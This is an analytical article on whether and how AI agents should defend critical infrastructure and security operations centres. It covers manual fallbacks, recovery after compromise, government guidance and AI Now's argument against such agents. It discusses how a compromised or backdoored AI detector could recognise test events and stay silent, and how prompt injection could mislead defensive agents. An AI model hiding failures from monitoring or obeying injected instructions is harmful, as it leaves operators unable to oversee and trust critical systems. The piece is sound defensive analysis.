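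The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want AI agents to stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. This is easy when the agent only gives advice, because the plant can keep running without it. If the agent sets the valves, something else has to take over when it stops. CISA and its partners therefore call for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for switching set in advance.

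Those thresholds work only if somebody notices that the AI has failed. A crash is easy to notice, but a compromised detector may keep reporting that all is well. Operators can insert a known test event every hour and check that it raises an alarm. This would reveal that the detector's alarm threshold had been raised, but would not catch a backdoor or an intruder who can recognise the tests.

### Manual work and lost skills

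The SOC with 20,000 alerts a day can read only 5% of them by hand, so its manual fallback is much weaker. Staff need to agree beforehand how to choose the 1,000 alerts they would read, because they won't have time to decide during an attack.

A SOC may also lose its AI even if nobody attacks it. ITPro mentions that US authorities temporarily imposed export controls amid concerns about powerful models such as Claude Mythos. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that human experts can't simply substitute for the new tools. It adds that the long-term question for government, defence and critical infrastructure is how to use the best tools without depending on them.

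CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may also miss safety-related information that the AI misses. Staff therefore need regular drills both in working without the AI and in noticing false output from an AI that still seems to work, such as a steady tank level on the screen while a handheld gauge shows it falling. A drill that begins with an announcement that the AI is off doesn't test whether staff would notice false output.

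Small organisations will find this hardest. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. With a list of safe disconnections tested in advance, that person would already know. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, wants government help with exercises that test whether operators can keep essential services running during a breach.

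### Restoring a trusted state

After a compromise, the order of repairs matters. A sensible sequence would be:

1. Working from a computer the intruder never reached, replace the secret keys and administrator passwords.
2. Restore the logs and the simple detectors.
3. Reinstall the model, its settings and its software from copies that predate the break-in.
4. Let the AI read data and give advice, and compare its verdicts with people's before restoring its other powers.

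Replacing the keys comes first because an intruder who holds the old ones could otherwise sign a malicious update for the rebuilt system. In a plant, staff should also compare the main instruments with independent gauges before letting any automatic control depend on those instruments. The last step follows the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to increase an agent's autonomy gradually and to reduce it after failures.

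Clean copies may not exist. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the intrusion after 60, every backup dates from after the break-in. The company then has to rebuild from the vendor's originals and retrain on data it has other reasons to trust. In its November alert, CISA asks security teams to be ready to collect and preserve evidence quickly, which matters here because a hurried reinstallation can destroy the records that would show when the break-in happened.

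### What governments advise

The OT principles of December 2025 are fairly permissive about using AI for prediction and advice. The agencies describe machine learning as typical for tasks such as predicting equipment failures. They are cautious about control, and want to limit active control by AI without a person involved. Compliance is voluntary. Several security vendors, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the document.

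The guidance on AI agents, published in May 2026, is stricter. Under it, organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Taken literally, this rules out many automated responses that vendors now sell, since locking an account or isolating a server is rarely low-risk. Neither document reports tests of its recommendations, so the recommendations are expert judgements about what should work.

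The NCSC helped write both documents, but it is part of GCHQ, the UK intelligence agency that, according to Computer Weekly, plans to build agentic AI into "machine-speed cyber defence". Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, addressed this tension in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker mostly needs a method that works, but a defender also needs permission to risk breaking a system that people use.

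Chismon proposes estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. These actions often advise a person without changing the system, much as tool A does. He also notes that teams can test an application before it goes live, when a mistake does little harm.

In November, the NCSC said that agentic defence would eventually be the best answer to attacks by AI agents, but that such programmes needed time to mature and basic security should come first. In an alert later that month, CISA recommended keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, practising response plans and naming the people authorised to contain an attack.

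### Should critical defence use AI agents at all?

The AI Now Institute would go further than these agencies. It argues from four premises:

1. Language models can't reliably separate untrusted data from instructions, and no change to the model will fix this.
2. Agents used for cyber defence have to read untrusted data.
3. A misled agent can do serious harm if it can run commands, reach critical systems or influence critical decisions.
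4. People working under time pressure won't reliably catch its mistakes.

It concludes that organisations shouldn't use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and that governments already adopting them should reconsider.

The first premise matches the NCSC's view of prompt injection, but that view is about guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. The second premise is true of most of the work.

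The third premise is too broad. AI Now's advice covers agents whose output only informs a critical decision, which would rule out tool A even though hostile text can't make it remove an existing alarm. Friendly Fire doesn't support such a broad ban, because it tested only agents that could run commands. The fourth premise is plausible, but it matters less when the agent can't do much damage.

AI Now also doesn't estimate what defenders would lose by going without agents. Its opponents start with that loss, arguing that attacks now move too fast for people. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. The researcher Florian Roth, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system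 offline can still take an hour.

If the time before attackers use the credentials follows an exponential distribution with a mean of eight minutes, a defence that acts after $t$ minutes is in time with probability $e^{-t/8}$. That is 88% after one minute, 37% after eight and about 0.06% after an hour. These figures are rough because the real distribution is unknown and the mean comes from a vendor. Late containment can still limit the damage, but an hour is clearly too long against attacks like these.

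Evidence on the number of attacks is thinner and has changed quickly. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace of software patches. By the end of November, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack tools, but it gave no figure. The company Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running such tools, but the tools began as legitimate testing software, so the count doesn't show how many of the machines belong to criminals.

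Even if attacks are this fast, the conclusion also depends on the premise that only an AI agent can respond in time. A fixed rule can lock an account within seconds without reading the attacker's text. Attackers can trigger such a rule with a forged alarm, but its designers can list beforehand everything it might do. Organisations can also respond faster by deciding in advance who may act, a feature of the FBI's Countershift programme that Eichenbaum praises. That doesn't help a utility where nobody is awake, and this situation is the strongest argument for some kind of automatic containment.

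Roth proposes leaving attackers less to reach by removing services, features and long-lived credentials that nobody can justify. Evidence from recent attacks supports him. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, among large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review, 88% of incidents began by one of four familiar routes, including phishing and flaws in public-facing applications. CISA also says that AI attack tools haven't changed the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they exploit.

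However, organisations have had this advice for years, and many still haven't followed it. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security argues that guidance alone won't close the gap and that companies can't counter autonomous attacks just by hiring more people. His company sells identity security, but his point is fair. A defender who rejects agents in favour of better basic security has to make those improvements.

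Much of the disagreement would disappear if defenders could prove that an automatic action was harmless. Chismon asks whether AI could analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. Software could then block all other routes at once without cutting off a legitimate user. He says this still needs research. The proof would hold only if the logs were complete and accurate.
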